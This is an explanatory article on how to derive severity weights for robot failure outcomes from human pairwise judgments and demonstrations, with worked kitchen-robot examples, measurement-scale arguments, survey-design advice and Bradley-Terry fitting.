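# Learning severity weights for robot failures from human judgments and demonstrations

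## What a severity weight does in a robot safety score

A robot that works around people can scrape a wall, spill a drink or injure somebody, and some of these failures are much worse than others. Engineers who compare two robots, or who train one to behave more safely, often want a single number for the harm each robot does. To get it, they count the failures of each kind, multiply each count by a severity weight, which is a number that represents how bad that kind of failure is, and add up the results.

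A robot's policy is the program that chooses its next movement based on sensor readings. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy on a task, from the instruction until the robot finishes or stops without finishing. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: an encoder that converts the images into features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces commands for the arm. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. This training doesn't include the information that a bruised hand is worse than a scratched door, so somebody has to add it.

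A severity weight applies to a failure outcome, which is a described result of the robot's behaviour that harms a person or property or breaks a safety rule. Examples are "bruises a bystander's hand" and "bumps a cupboard door".

### The weighted cost and its budget

Number the kinds of failure outcome 1 to k. If a rollout contains n₁ failures of the first kind, n₂ of the second and so on, and the severity weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the cost of the rollout is

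C = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ.

Training then usually takes the form of a constrained problem. Write R for the reward a rollout earns by doing its task, E for the average over many rollouts, and d for the cost budget:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A constrained Markov decision process looks for the policy that does the task best among those whose average cost stays within the budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argued for making this the standard way to state safety requirements. They objected to the obvious alternative, subtracting a penalty for failures from the reward, because no formula converts the safety a designer wants into the right size of penalty. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe robot, and one that is too large can stop the robot from learning anything.

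A budget removes the need to weigh failures against task success, but not against each other, because C already combines the failures before the budget is applied. The budget also has no meaning apart from the weights. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25, but a reader can't interpret that limit without knowing how much each failure adds to the cost.

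One way around this is to set a separate limit on each kind of failure instead of adding them together. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up its training problem this way. Its algorithm attaches a multiplier to each constraint and tunes it during training. At the solution, a multiplier measures how much the reward would increase if the limit were slightly looser, not how severe the failure is, so it can be large for a trivial failure that is hard to avoid. Someone still has to decide how many bruises and how many bumps to allow per thousand rollouts, and that requires judging how severe each one is.

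### Two policies in a kitchen

Suppose an engineer wants to know which of two policies is safer, and tests each on the same kitchen task for 100 rollouts. Policy P bumps a cupboard 38 times and hurts nobody. Policy Q bumps the cupboard only twice, but it also bruises a person's hand twice.

If a bump has weight 1 and a bruise has weight w, P's total cost is 38, since P caused no bruises, and Q's is 2 + 2w. The totals are equal when w = 18. This is the break-even ratio, the ratio of two severity weights at which two policies have the same total cost.

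| Weight of a bruise (bump = 1) | Total cost of P | Total cost of Q | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Q |
| 10 | 38 | 22 | Q |
| 18 | 38 | 38 | tie |
| 30 | 38 | 62 | P |
| 100 | 38 | 202 | P |

The robots behave identically in every row, so the weight alone determines which policy the engineer calls safer. The break-even ratio depends only on the counts. Q has 36 fewer bumps and 2 more bruises, so the ratio is 36 divided by 2, or 18. The ratio would have been 36 if Q had bruised one hand and 12 if it had bruised three. The engineer therefore does not need an exact weight for a bruise here, only good grounds for putting it above or below 18.

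A budget adds a second threshold. Suppose the average cost per rollout must stay below 0.5, or 50 per hundred rollouts. P passes at 0.38, and Q passes as long as a bruise has a weight below 24. With a weight of 20, Q has a higher average cost than P but still passes, so a procedure that maximises reward within the budget will choose Q if it does the task better than P.

At a weight of 18, P and Q also tie only in their average severity. If every failure falls in a different rollout, P has 38 rollouts with a severity of 1, while Q has two with a severity of 1 and two with a severity of 18. Ray and colleagues mention other kinds of constraint that can distinguish them, such as a limit on the average severity of the worst few per cent of rollouts. On the worst 2 per cent, Q averages 18 and P averages 1. Such a limit may well be better for a kitchen, but it uses the same weights.

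### Equal counting

Setting every weight to 1 is still a judgment about severity, because it counts a bruised hand the same as a bumped cupboard. With those weights, Q comes out more than nine times as safe as P, as the first row of the table shows. Leaving a failure off the list is also a judgment, since it gives that failure a weight of zero.

Equal counting is common in practice. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to an unsafe interaction "regardless of source", whether the simulated robot had touched a fragile vase or strayed into a danger zone. Zhang and colleagues also assign a cost of 1 per violation and add up all the types, but they count some types at every time step at which the violation holds and others only once, when the bad behaviour ends. Getting stuck in a corner is counted at every step and knocking a knife off a table edge is counted once, so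 ten steps in the corner add ten to the total and the falling knife adds one. The corner therefore counts ten times as much as the knife, although nobody intended that. The kitchen example counts each event once, however long the contact lasts.

### Why the weights need a ratio scale

The sum in the formula for C is meaningful only for certain kinds of numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information, and his classification is still the usual starting point.

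An ordinal scale gives only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10 in steps that aren't necessarily equal. Many robot severity ratings are ordinal too. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, puts obstacles into tiers, with people and animals at the top. Tiers can rank a bruise above a bump, but bump and bruise weights of (1, 2) and (1, 100) both fit that ranking. Q's weighted total is 6 with the first pair, compared with 38 for P, but rises to 202 with the second.

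Sometimes the order of the weights is enough to compare two policies. In the kitchen, the weighted total equals the weight of a bump times the number of all failures, plus the extra weight of a bruise times the number of bruises. So if one policy has no more failures and no more bruises than another, its total is no higher under any weights that rank a bruise above a bump. The order doesn't decide between P and Q, because Q has fewer failures (4 against 38) but P has fewer bruises.

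An interval scale adds meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary, which is why 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30. Suppose a survey yields severities on such a scale, 1 for a bump and 30 for a bruise. P's total severity is 38 and Q's is 62, so P looks safer. Since the zero is arbitrary, 11 and 40 would describe the survey just as well. With those weights, P's total is 418 and Q's is 102, so Q looks safer, although no judge changed an opinion. This happens because the shift added 10 for every failure and P has many more failures. Interval-scale weights give a reliable comparison only when the policies have the same total number of failures.

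On a ratio scale, zero means that the thing being measured is absent, as with length or mass, and only the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the weighted cost of P to 380 and that of Q to 620, but their order and the break-even ratio of 18 stay the same. The only other change the engineer must make is to multiply the budget by ten, because otherwise policies that used to pass will fail. The weighted cost needs a ratio scale. Stevens gives a quick check that a scale is not a ratio scale if it would work just as well with a constant added to every value.

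Equal scores on a common scale are no evidence that two failures deserve equal weights. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a robot overshoots each safety limit. A contact force of 400 newtons, twice the limit, scores 1, and so does tilting a held object by 30 degrees, also twice the limit. Fan and colleagues state that these top scores do not represent equal harm.

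Stevens granted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal data, and he thought that banning the practice would do no good. But he warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. This is a serious problem for robot failures, since it is hard to believe that the step from a bump to a bruise equals the step from a bruise to a broken wrist.

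The sum also assumes that harms add, so that two bruises are exactly twice as bad as one. The physicist Norman Campbell held that a quantity can be measured in the full sense only if it has a real operation of addition, such as laying rods end to end, but Stevens disagreed. For failures, the closest equivalent is asking people whether 18 bumped cupboards, taken together, are about as bad as one bruised hand. Some people will have an answer, but others will hold that no number of bumps could equal a bruise. A weighted sum is the wrong model for that view because no finite weight expresses it.

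### Severity apart from probability, blame and task failure

A severity weight answers one question: how bad is this outcome, given that it happened? Several neighbouring questions tend to leak into the answer.

Probability causes the most trouble because the formula already includes it. The count nᵢ, averaged over many rollouts, measures how often a failure happens. If a judge rates bruises as less severe because they are rare, or more severe because hands move unpredictably, frequency is counted twice. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), which plans robot motion to limit the damage from breakdowns, separates severity from probability: spilling hot coffee is worse than spilling iced water, even when the two are about equally likely. The tiers for household navigation also list severity and likelihood in separate columns. People rank highest in both, whereas fragile and robust objects differ only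 in severity. A weight taken from an overall risk tier would therefore count likelihood a second time.

Multiplying two ratings also doesn't always give a usable risk number. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test of whether robots notice hidden hazards, has annotators rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, where a likelihood of 1 means "impossible". Multiplying the two would give an impossible accident of severity 5 the same score as an imminent one of severity 1, because "impossible" is rated 1 rather than the 0 that a ratio scale would require.

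Blame concerns the cause of an outcome. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup, and note that the event "records an outcome, not its cause". The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen a poor grip or moved too late. The bruises in the kitchen are similar. The arm may have reacted slowly, or the person may have reached across it without looking, but the hand hurts the same either way. The cause matters a great deal for repairs and liability, and an engineer can record it separately without changing the severity weight.

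Failing at the task is different from causing harm. A robot that leaves the dishes in the sink has harmed nobody, and its failure already shows up as lost reward. Zhang and colleagues built test scenes in which almost no policy could succeed. In those scenes, a policy trained only for task success had an average cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for one trained with safety constraints. Fan and colleagues found that even among successful rollouts in a simulated kitchen, between 38 and 56 per cent broke at least one safety rule.

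### Where the numbers come from

Designers often choose severity weights by hand. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) has a vision-language model rate camera frames for signs of danger, then combines the ratings using hand-set integer weights, including 5 for touching an obstacle, 5 for being close to one and 2 for an obstacle hidden from view. These weights apply mostly to warning signs rather than harms, but the arithmetic is the same. *ShieldVLA* then fits the total to rollouts labelled safe or unsafe. The fit adjusts only a multiplier and an offset, which change the score's unit and zero point but not the 5 to 2 ratio the designers chose.

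Three main methods improve on simply picking the weights. People can compare failures in pairs and say which is worse, and a statistical model such as the Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into scores. An algorithm can infer from demonstrations of safe behaviour what the demonstrator was avoiding and how much they would give up to avoid it. A panel of experts can also state the weights directly, usually over several rounds. Ray and colleagues expected methods that learn reward functions from human data to work for cost functions too. They conjectured that a learned cost function would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward function, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

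## Choosing the failures and wording the questions

Pairwise comparisons and expert panels both start from a list of failure outcomes, and the choice and wording of those outcomes can affect the weights. Researchers have asked people about robot failures for years, but mostly to study trust, and a robot can lose a lot of trust without doing any harm.

### What people respond to when a robot fails

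A survey at the University of Hertfordshire comes closest to asking about severity alone. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, gave 50 adults a list of 20 errors by an imaginary home robot. Each person rated every error from 1 (a small error) to 7 (a big one). The researchers didn't describe the robot, because they wanted ratings of the errors rather than of a particular machine. These are some of the results:

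| What the robot does | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a phone in the toaster instead of charging it | 6.18 | 1.20 |
| Reveals private information to a visitor | 6.12 | 1.48 |
| Forgets to turn off the cooker | 5.62 | 1.72 |
| Brings a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.28 | 1.94 |
| Burns a T-shirt while ironing it | 4.44 | 1.76 |
| Brings an orange instead of a cup of coffee | 4.04 | 2.21 |
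| Knocks a vase to the floor | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| Brings the wrong piece of a puzzle | 2.56 | 1.50 |

On average, people distinguished danger and loss of privacy from nuisance, but individuals disagreed a lot. For 16 of the 20 errors, ratings ranged from 1 to 7. *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* (2017), the first publication on the survey, describes the ratings as consistent, and neither age nor gender made a significant difference. The lack of age and gender differences is weak evidence of agreement, since two people of the same age and gender can still disagree completely.

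The averages would also make poor severity weights. On a scale from 1 to 7, no failure can weigh more than seven times as much as another. The break-even ratio in the kitchen example is 18, so policy Q would be scored as safer however the judges rated bruises.

People's trust in a robot does depend on how severe its errors are. In a second experiment, Rossi and colleagues analysed the answers of 154 people who followed an online story in which a robot did ten tasks before a fire broke out in the kitchen. Most of those who saw severe errors both early and late in the story refused to let the robot deal with the fire.

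Morales Garza (2018), in *Failure Is an Option*, tested trust in person at Carnegie Mellon University. Sixty-four people watched a Baxter, a large two-armed robot, pack groceries, and each saw three failures. In one, the robot either threw a foam potato past the person's shoulder or waved a cereal box close to them. In another, it either crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole grocery bag off the table. In the third, it only struggled to pick up a box. Trust averaged 4.87 out of 10 among people who saw the grocery bag fall and 5.92 among those who saw the crushed crisps. Whether the robot threw the potato or waved the box made no significant difference to this trust score, although 53 of the 64 people moved away during that failure.

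Morales Garza also measured severity directly by asking people how much they agreed that "the failure of the robot was severe". The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. The wording may be partly responsible, because everyone had seen three failures and the statement didn't specify which one.

A more severe failure can even lower trust less than a milder one. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed each of 326 people one of 11 videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before and after the video, each person bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. Together, the bet and rating gave a score for perceived reliability from −5 to 5. When the robot failed to pick up the bottle, the score fell by 3.40 on average,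 and when it froze for 15 seconds, by 2.46. When it threw away a stapler instead of the bottle, the score fell by only 0.67, and when it threw away a reusable thermos, the score rose by 0.19.

The evidence for differences between the failures fell just short of the researchers' threshold, but using these numbers as severities would mean treating a harmless pause as worse than the loss of somebody's thermos. In five of the videos the robot failed and then succeeded, and the failure had no measurable effect on its perceived reliability, but a later success would not undo an injury such as a bruised hand.

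Customer reviews measure something closer to annoyance than to severity. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2022) compared the failures described in 10,072 Amazon reviews with the star ratings. The reviews covered robots that clean floors, pools and grills or mow lawns. Robots that broke or stopped working lost the most stars. Safety failures were among those that affected ratings least, probably because they were rare and mostly involved damage to property. A model that predicts star ratings gives little weight to rare failures, even one that badly injures one customer in ten thousand.

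### How finely to split the failures

All failures of one kind get the same weight, so they should be about equally bad. Honig and colleagues found 119 recurring failures and grouped them into 12 types. These types are too coarse for severity weights, because the safety type includes both bumping into walls and catching fire. The full list is unwieldy, since 119 failures form 7,021 pairs to compare, while 12 types form 66. Some failures also belong to several types, so a weighted sum would count them more than once.

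Defining a kind of failure too broadly can change which policy looks safer. Suppose the judges read "a bruised hand", picture a mild bruise and give it a weight of 12. Q's total is then 26, lower than P's 38, so Q looks safer. But if one of Q's two bruises was a faint mark with a weight of 6 and the other was a painful swelling with a weight of 40, Q's total should be 48, and P is safer.

Judges tend to split into two groups when a kind of failure is too broad, because they are picturing different injuries. The engineer can merge kinds that are too narrow, which lead to ties and to judges changing their answers when they see the same pair again. There is no point in splitting a kind if nobody can tell the two halves apart in the robot's logs.

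### The event or its consequence

An engineer can describe the same failure as an event, such as "the arm presses on a hand with a force of 150 newtons", or as a consequence, such as "a bruise that is sore for a week". The event is easier to log because a force sensor can record it. But few people know what 150 newtons does to a hand, so they would have to guess the injury and its likelihood before judging how bad the failure is.

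Rossi and colleagues mostly described events rather than their consequences. Their item about the dishwashing tablet leaves open whether anybody swallows it, and its ratings ranged from 2 to 7. The item about the orange had the widest spread. Some people may have rated the inconvenience, while others considered what else such a robot would get wrong. Stating the consequence doesn't guarantee agreement, since ratings of the burnt T-shirt and the fallen vase varied nearly as much as those of the tablet. But it increases the chance that judges are disagreeing about severity and not about what happened.

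It is usually better to show judges the consequence of a failure and calculate the weights of the logged events afterwards. If contact at a given force causes a bruise 30 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing, and a bruise has a weight of 20, then the contact has a weight of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The 30 per cent should come from injury data. This calculation requires separate entries for contact and injury, but the list by Honig and colleagues combines running into a person or animal and causing them pain in a single entry.

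### Degrees of the same failure

A bruise can be a faint mark, or it can be painful enough that the person can't hold a pan. When Rossi and colleagues invited people to add their own examples, about 60 per cent of those who did described small errors as reversible or as ones the robot can take care of. This suggests describing degrees of severity in terms of recovery, including how long the hand hurts, what the person can't do in the meantime, and whether somebody can repair the damage. Three levels might be enough for a bruise: sore for a day, sore for a week, and too painful to grip anything for two weeks.

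For a failure whose size varies continuously, such as a coffee spill, the engineer can ask about three or four amounts and interpolate between the answers. Asking about one amount and scaling the answer up is riskier, because spilling a litre on the carpet may not be ten times as bad as spilling a tenth of a litre.

Levels also provide a check on the judges. Anyone who rates the one-day bruise as worse than the two-week injury has probably misread the question or stopped paying attention. If most judges can't tell two neighbouring levels apart, one of those levels can be removed.

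### Text, video or a real robot

Text is cheap to produce and can describe injuries that nobody could ethically stage, but readers fill in whatever the description leaves out. Video leaves out less, but people still misread it. Violette and colleagues asked every viewer whether the robot had moved the bottle, and found that 42 per cent of viewers thought the robot had succeeded when it threw away the thermos and left the bottle on the table. Any survey that uses video needs a question like that. Video also shows how clumsy the robot is, which affects trust.

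A simulation can replay the same movement with different outcomes, including ones too dangerous to film, but viewers can misread it just as easily. It is more useful for comparing whole rollouts than for judging a single injury, which a written description usually conveys more clearly.

Experiments with a real robot can provoke genuine reactions, but only to mild failures. Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2022), in *Is it personal?*, pointed out that the Baxter's arm was slow, its potato was foam and the groceries didn't belong to the participants. In their own three experiments, 132 people sorted laundry with a robot. Trust was lower than in a session without failures when the failures put people's own clothes or money at risk. It made no difference whether the robot misgendered the participant or the experimenter. Since ownership may matter, the description of a broken cup should include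 whose cup it was.

Earlier failures can also affect how people judge later ones. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times without harming anything. Their ratings of trust and intelligence depended on the previous failures as well as the current one. The same may be true of severity ratings, so each judge should see the outcomes in a different random order.

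Choosing the judges partly determines whose interests count. Customers write reviews, and a visitor with a bruised hand is unlikely to write one. One woman in the Hertfordshire survey asked how much she had paid for the imaginary robot, because she would be less tolerant of an expensive one. A panel for a kitchen robot should therefore include people who would be in the room with it but wouldn't own or use it. Online panels should also be checked for answers written by language models. Violette and colleagues removed 11 people whose written explanations seemed to come from a language model, including one explanation that referred to earlier videos before the person had seen any.

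### A question for the kitchen

For the choice between P and Q, a usable question might read:

> A household robot works in a kitchen. Suppose both of these outcomes have happened.
>
> A. One visitor has a bruised hand. It is sore for a week but still usable, and then it heals completely.
>
> B. Eighteen of the owner's cupboard doors each have a small scratch. They still open and close normally.
>
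> Which outcome is worse, or are they about equally bad?

The question compares one bruise with eighteen scratches to test the break-even ratio. Comparing one bruise with one scratch wouldn't help the engineer choose, because almost everyone would say the bruise is worse. A judge who picks A gives a bruise a weight above 18 and favours P, and a judge who picks B favours Q. The engineer should also try other numbers with other judges, in case the number sways the answers. The scratches have to match the damage P's bumps do to the cupboards.

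The first faulty version mixes in likelihood:

> Which worries you more: a robot that might occasionally bruise a visitor's hand, or one that keeps scratching cupboard doors?

Suppose a judge thinks a bruise is 20 times as bad as a scratch. With that weight, Q's total is 42 and P ranks as safer. But the wording of the question encourages the judge to discount the bruise for being rare. If the judge knows there were 2 bruises and 38 bumps, and discounts fully, the weight falls to 20 × 2/38, or about 1.05. Q's total then drops to about 4, and Q looks far safer, because the rarity of bruises now lowers both their count and their weight.

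The second faulty version mixes in blame:

> Which is the worse mistake: carelessly swinging an arm into a visitor who is standing still, or scratching eighteen cupboard doors?

With "carelessly" and "mistake", the question is about the robot's conduct and no longer mentions the injury. People readily judge that conduct. In the experiment by Morales Garza, 31 of the 64 participants said that the failures were not accidental, and 17 said that they were accidental. The 31 were right in one sense, because the researchers had programmed the failures. To test for blame, the engineer can describe the same bruise to all the judges, but tell half of them that the visitor stood still and the other half that the visitor reached across the moving arm. If the two halves give different weights, blame has probably affected the answers.

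## Turning pairwise comparisons into weights

The answers to questions like these are counts of how many judges called each outcome in a pair worse. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned such counts into severity scores for crimes in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). *Crime Index With Thurstone's Scaling of Crime Severity* (Kwan, Ip and Kwan, 2000) used his method to weight 15 types of crime in an index for Hong Kong, much as an engineer weights failures in a robot's cost function.

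### Choosing the pairs

Judges don't have to compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n outcomes, as long as a chain of comparisons links every outcome to every other. If they only compare bruises with burns and scratches with dents, their answers don't show whether a burn is worse than a dent.

Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and linking them takes at least 9. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*), comparing only neighbours on the scale was about as accurate as comparing every pair with the same total number of answers, and the estimates were more stable. But the engineer needs a rough ranking first to identify the neighbours, and errors build up along the chain. A few pairs that skip a neighbour provide a check.

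Each pair also needs many answers. In the simulations, estimates could be very imprecise with fewer than 20 judges. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise giving all judges the same pairs and having each judge repeat every pair at least three times, which makes careless judges easier to spot. The order of the two outcomes should also vary, in case judges favour whichever comes first.

### The Bradley-Terry model

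The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a score s, with higher scores for worse outcomes. The probability that a judge calls outcome i worse than outcome j is

P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Judges split evenly on which of two outcomes is worse when their scores are equal. When the scores differ by 1, judges call the higher-scoring outcome worse in 73 per cent of answers, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for 3. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) write the same model using πᵢ = e^sᵢ, which they call the worth of an item. The probability that a judge calls i worse than j is then πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), and the odds are πᵢ/πⱼ.

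Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction. The engineer therefore has to fix one score, and here the bumped cupboard gets 0.

Suppose 100 judges each answer three questions about the kitchen. Of these judges, 73 say a broken cup is worse than a bump, 88 say a bruise is worse than a broken cup, and 95 say a bruise is worse than a bump. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make these answers most probable. With these scores, the model's predicted total of "worse" judgments for each outcome equals the observed total. The observed totals are 32 for the bump (27 + 5), 85 for the cup (73 + 12) and 183 for the bruise (88 + 95).

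Butler and Whelan describe a simple way to find the solution, which Ford published in 1957. Start with every worth at 1. Then replace each outcome's worth with

πᵢ = (times judges called i worse) / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of answers comparing i with j, and repeat. In the kitchen, the bruise has 5.7 times the worth of the bump after one round and 9.0 times after two. The ratio eventually settles at about 19.5. The scores are then 0 for the bump, 0.99 for the cup and 2.97 for the bruise, or about 0, 1 and 3. They predict 72.9, 87.9 and 95.1 answers out of 100, very close to the actual counts.

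Thurstone's model differs in how it represents a judge's uncertainty. Each time a judge considers an outcome, the impression of its severity varies around the outcome's score according to a normal distribution, and the judge picks the outcome with the worse impression. In the common version, where all outcomes have the same spread, the probability is

P(i worse than j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the difference between two impressions. The inverse of Φ is called the probit, so this is also known as the probit version. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set σ to about 1.48, so that a difference of one unit means 75 per cent of judges agree.

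### Two conversions, two winners

A score of 0 for the bump can't be its weight, since bumps would then carry no penalty. Exponentiating the scores or adding 1 to each of them would give positive weights.

| Conversion | Weight of a bump | Weight of a broken cup | Weight of a bruise | Total cost of P | Total cost of Q | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiate the score | 1 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 38 | 41 | P |
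| Add 1 to the score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38 | 10 | Q |

The break-even ratio is 18, so the two conversions lead to different choices of policy. Both use the same scores and therefore predict the same answers from the judges, so we can't tell which conversion is right from those answers, however many judges we ask.

Exponentiating treats the odds as a severity ratio. If the odds are 19.5 to 1 that a judge calls a bruise worse than a bump, a bruise counts as 19.5 times as bad. This is an assumption, because the model would fit exactly as well if the severity ratio were the square root of the odds, which would make a bruise only 4.4 times as bad.

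Researchers who train robots usually assume something closer to the other conversion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) makes the probability depend on the difference between the total costs of two rollouts. Differences between scores are then differences in cost, but the cost of a bump remains unknown. Adding 1 to every score was arbitrary, and adding 0.1 instead would make a bruise about 31 times as bad as a bump, which favours P again. Fixing the zero requires an anchor outcome, as in the disability weights discussed later.

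Thurstone's model has a similar problem. Exponentiating magnifies small differences, including those between the two models, which Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider minor enough to make the choice a matter of preference. In their units, 95 per cent agreement corresponds to a difference of 2.44, which becomes a ratio of about 11.5 in favour of Q when exponentiated. The ratio would be different in other units.

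*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) found that people's direct estimates of how many times worse one crime was than another correlated very highly with the probabilities from paired comparisons. This is good evidence that the two methods measure something similar, but weak evidence for any particular conversion, because highly correlated weights can still lead to different conclusions. The two sets of kitchen weights in the table have a correlation of 0.97, but a different policy is safer under each set.

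### Fitting weights to whole rollouts

Judges can also compare whole rollouts that contain several failures. If rollout A contains nₖ(A) failures of kind k, the model becomes

P(A worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β Σ wₖ(nₖ(A) − nₖ(B))).

Each weight now appears directly in the formula, multiplied by the difference in the number of failures of that kind. For a failure that varies in size, nₖ can be an amount, such as millilitres of spilled coffee. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls β the rationality coefficient. A higher β means judges choose the worse rollout more consistently. The answers determine only the products βwₖ, so β affects the unit of the weights but not their ratios.

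*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) fits one penalty weight per feature in this way, but averages over the length of each rollout. Averaging would be a mistake for the kitchen, because a bruise in a two-minute rollout would count half as much as the same bruise in a one-minute rollout.

A rollout without failures has zero cost in this version, so the weights can have a meaningful zero, but only if the judges compare rollouts with different total numbers of failures. If every rollout contains exactly one failure, adding the same amount to every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary again.

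Suppose 95 of 100 judges say that one bruise is worse than one bump, and 70 of 100 say it is worse than ten bumps. The log-odds (natural log) are 2.94 for one bump and 0.85 for ten. The extra nine bumps account for the difference of 2.10, so each has a weight of about 0.233 in units of 1/β. The bruise has a weight of 2.94 + 0.233, or about 3.18. A bruise is therefore 13.6 times as bad as a bump, and Q has the lower cost.

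This ratio assumes that ten bumps are ten times as bad as one and that judges are equally consistent on both questions, but it doesn't require choosing a conversion afterwards. Asking about 5 and 20 bumps as well would test the assumptions together, since the log-odds should fall by the same amount for each additional bump if they hold.

### Intervals

Even if exponentiating were right, 100 judges would be too few to decide between P and Q. When 95 of 100 judges agree, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the proportion runs from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent. This corresponds to odds between about 8 and 45, and the break-even ratio of 18 is well within that range.

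The other two comparisons help, because the cup links the bump to the bruise. If all 300 answers are independent, the interval from the full Bradley-Terry fit is about 11 to 35, which still includes 18. Raising its lower end above 18 would take about 16,000 answers with the same proportions. If the engineer adds 1 to the scores instead, the interval for a bruise's weight is only 3.4 to 4.5, and every value in it favours Q. The choice of conversion therefore matters more than the sampling error.

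Answers from one judge are rarely independent, so Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk resample judges rather than answers. They draw a new group of the same size from the original judges, allowing repeats, and refit the scores. They repeat this at least 500 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

This procedure can fail when few judges dissent. Suppose the engineer fits a single pair on which 97 of 100 judges agree. About 4.8 per cent of the resampled groups will contain none of the three dissenters, and those groups give infinite scores. Because they make up more than 2.5 per cent of the results, the interval has no upper limit. With five dissenters, only about 0.6 per cent of the groups contain no dissenters, so the interval has an upper limit.

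### Choosing the next question

Bıyık points out that a comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit of information, and often much less. In active query selection, an algorithm chooses each question based on the answers so far.

One popular method, volume removal, selects questions whose two answers seem equally likely. Bıyık proves that asking somebody to compare two identical options is optimal by this standard, although the answer contains no information. Even when the options differ, they can be so similar that people struggle to choose.

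Maximising information gain avoids this. Suppose the engineer thinks a bruise is equally likely to be 5 or 50 times as bad as a scratch. Judges asked whether one bruise or 18 scratches is worse should choose the scratches if the ratio is 5 and the bruise if it is 50, so one reliable answer provides nearly one bit of information. The question is also easy for a judge with either view. In simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), robots that chose questions by information gain learned people's preferences faster than those that used volume removal. That paper and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also cover when to stop asking questions.

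*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a list of items. For each candidate pair, the algorithm calculates how much the estimated scores would change after each possible answer, and weights each change by the probability of that answer. It usually skips pairs whose result is already obvious. It can also select a batch of n − 1 pairs that links all n items. In tests on simulated data and on real judgments of images and videos, it produced more accurate scores than existing methods.

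The engineer may not need precise scores for the whole list to choose between P and Q. If 60 of 100 judges say that one bruise is worse than 18 scratches, the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from just over 50 to 69 per cent. Most judges then put the ratio of bruise to scratch severity above 18, so the engineer can favour P without converting scores to weights.

### Unanimous answers

If a broken wrist is added to the list, all 100 judges might call it worse than a bruise. With a score difference of 5, the model predicts 99.3 per cent agreement, and with a difference of 10, it predicts 99.995 per cent. Every increase in the difference makes the unanimous answer more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

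Ford showed that the scores are finite exactly when the outcomes can't be split into two groups such that judges always call those in one group worse than those in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes this condition using a graph, with an arrow from i to j if at least one judge called i worse than j. The scores are finite only if a path of arrows leads from every outcome to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that choosing pairs that link all the outcomes is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the arrows depend on the judges' answers. Thurstone's model has the same problem, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

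Butler and Whelan warn that when a fitting procedure reaches its step limit, the cause is usually that some scores have no finite estimate. The last number the software produced may look like an ordinary score, but it depends on when the procedure stopped. They recommend checking the graph before fitting.

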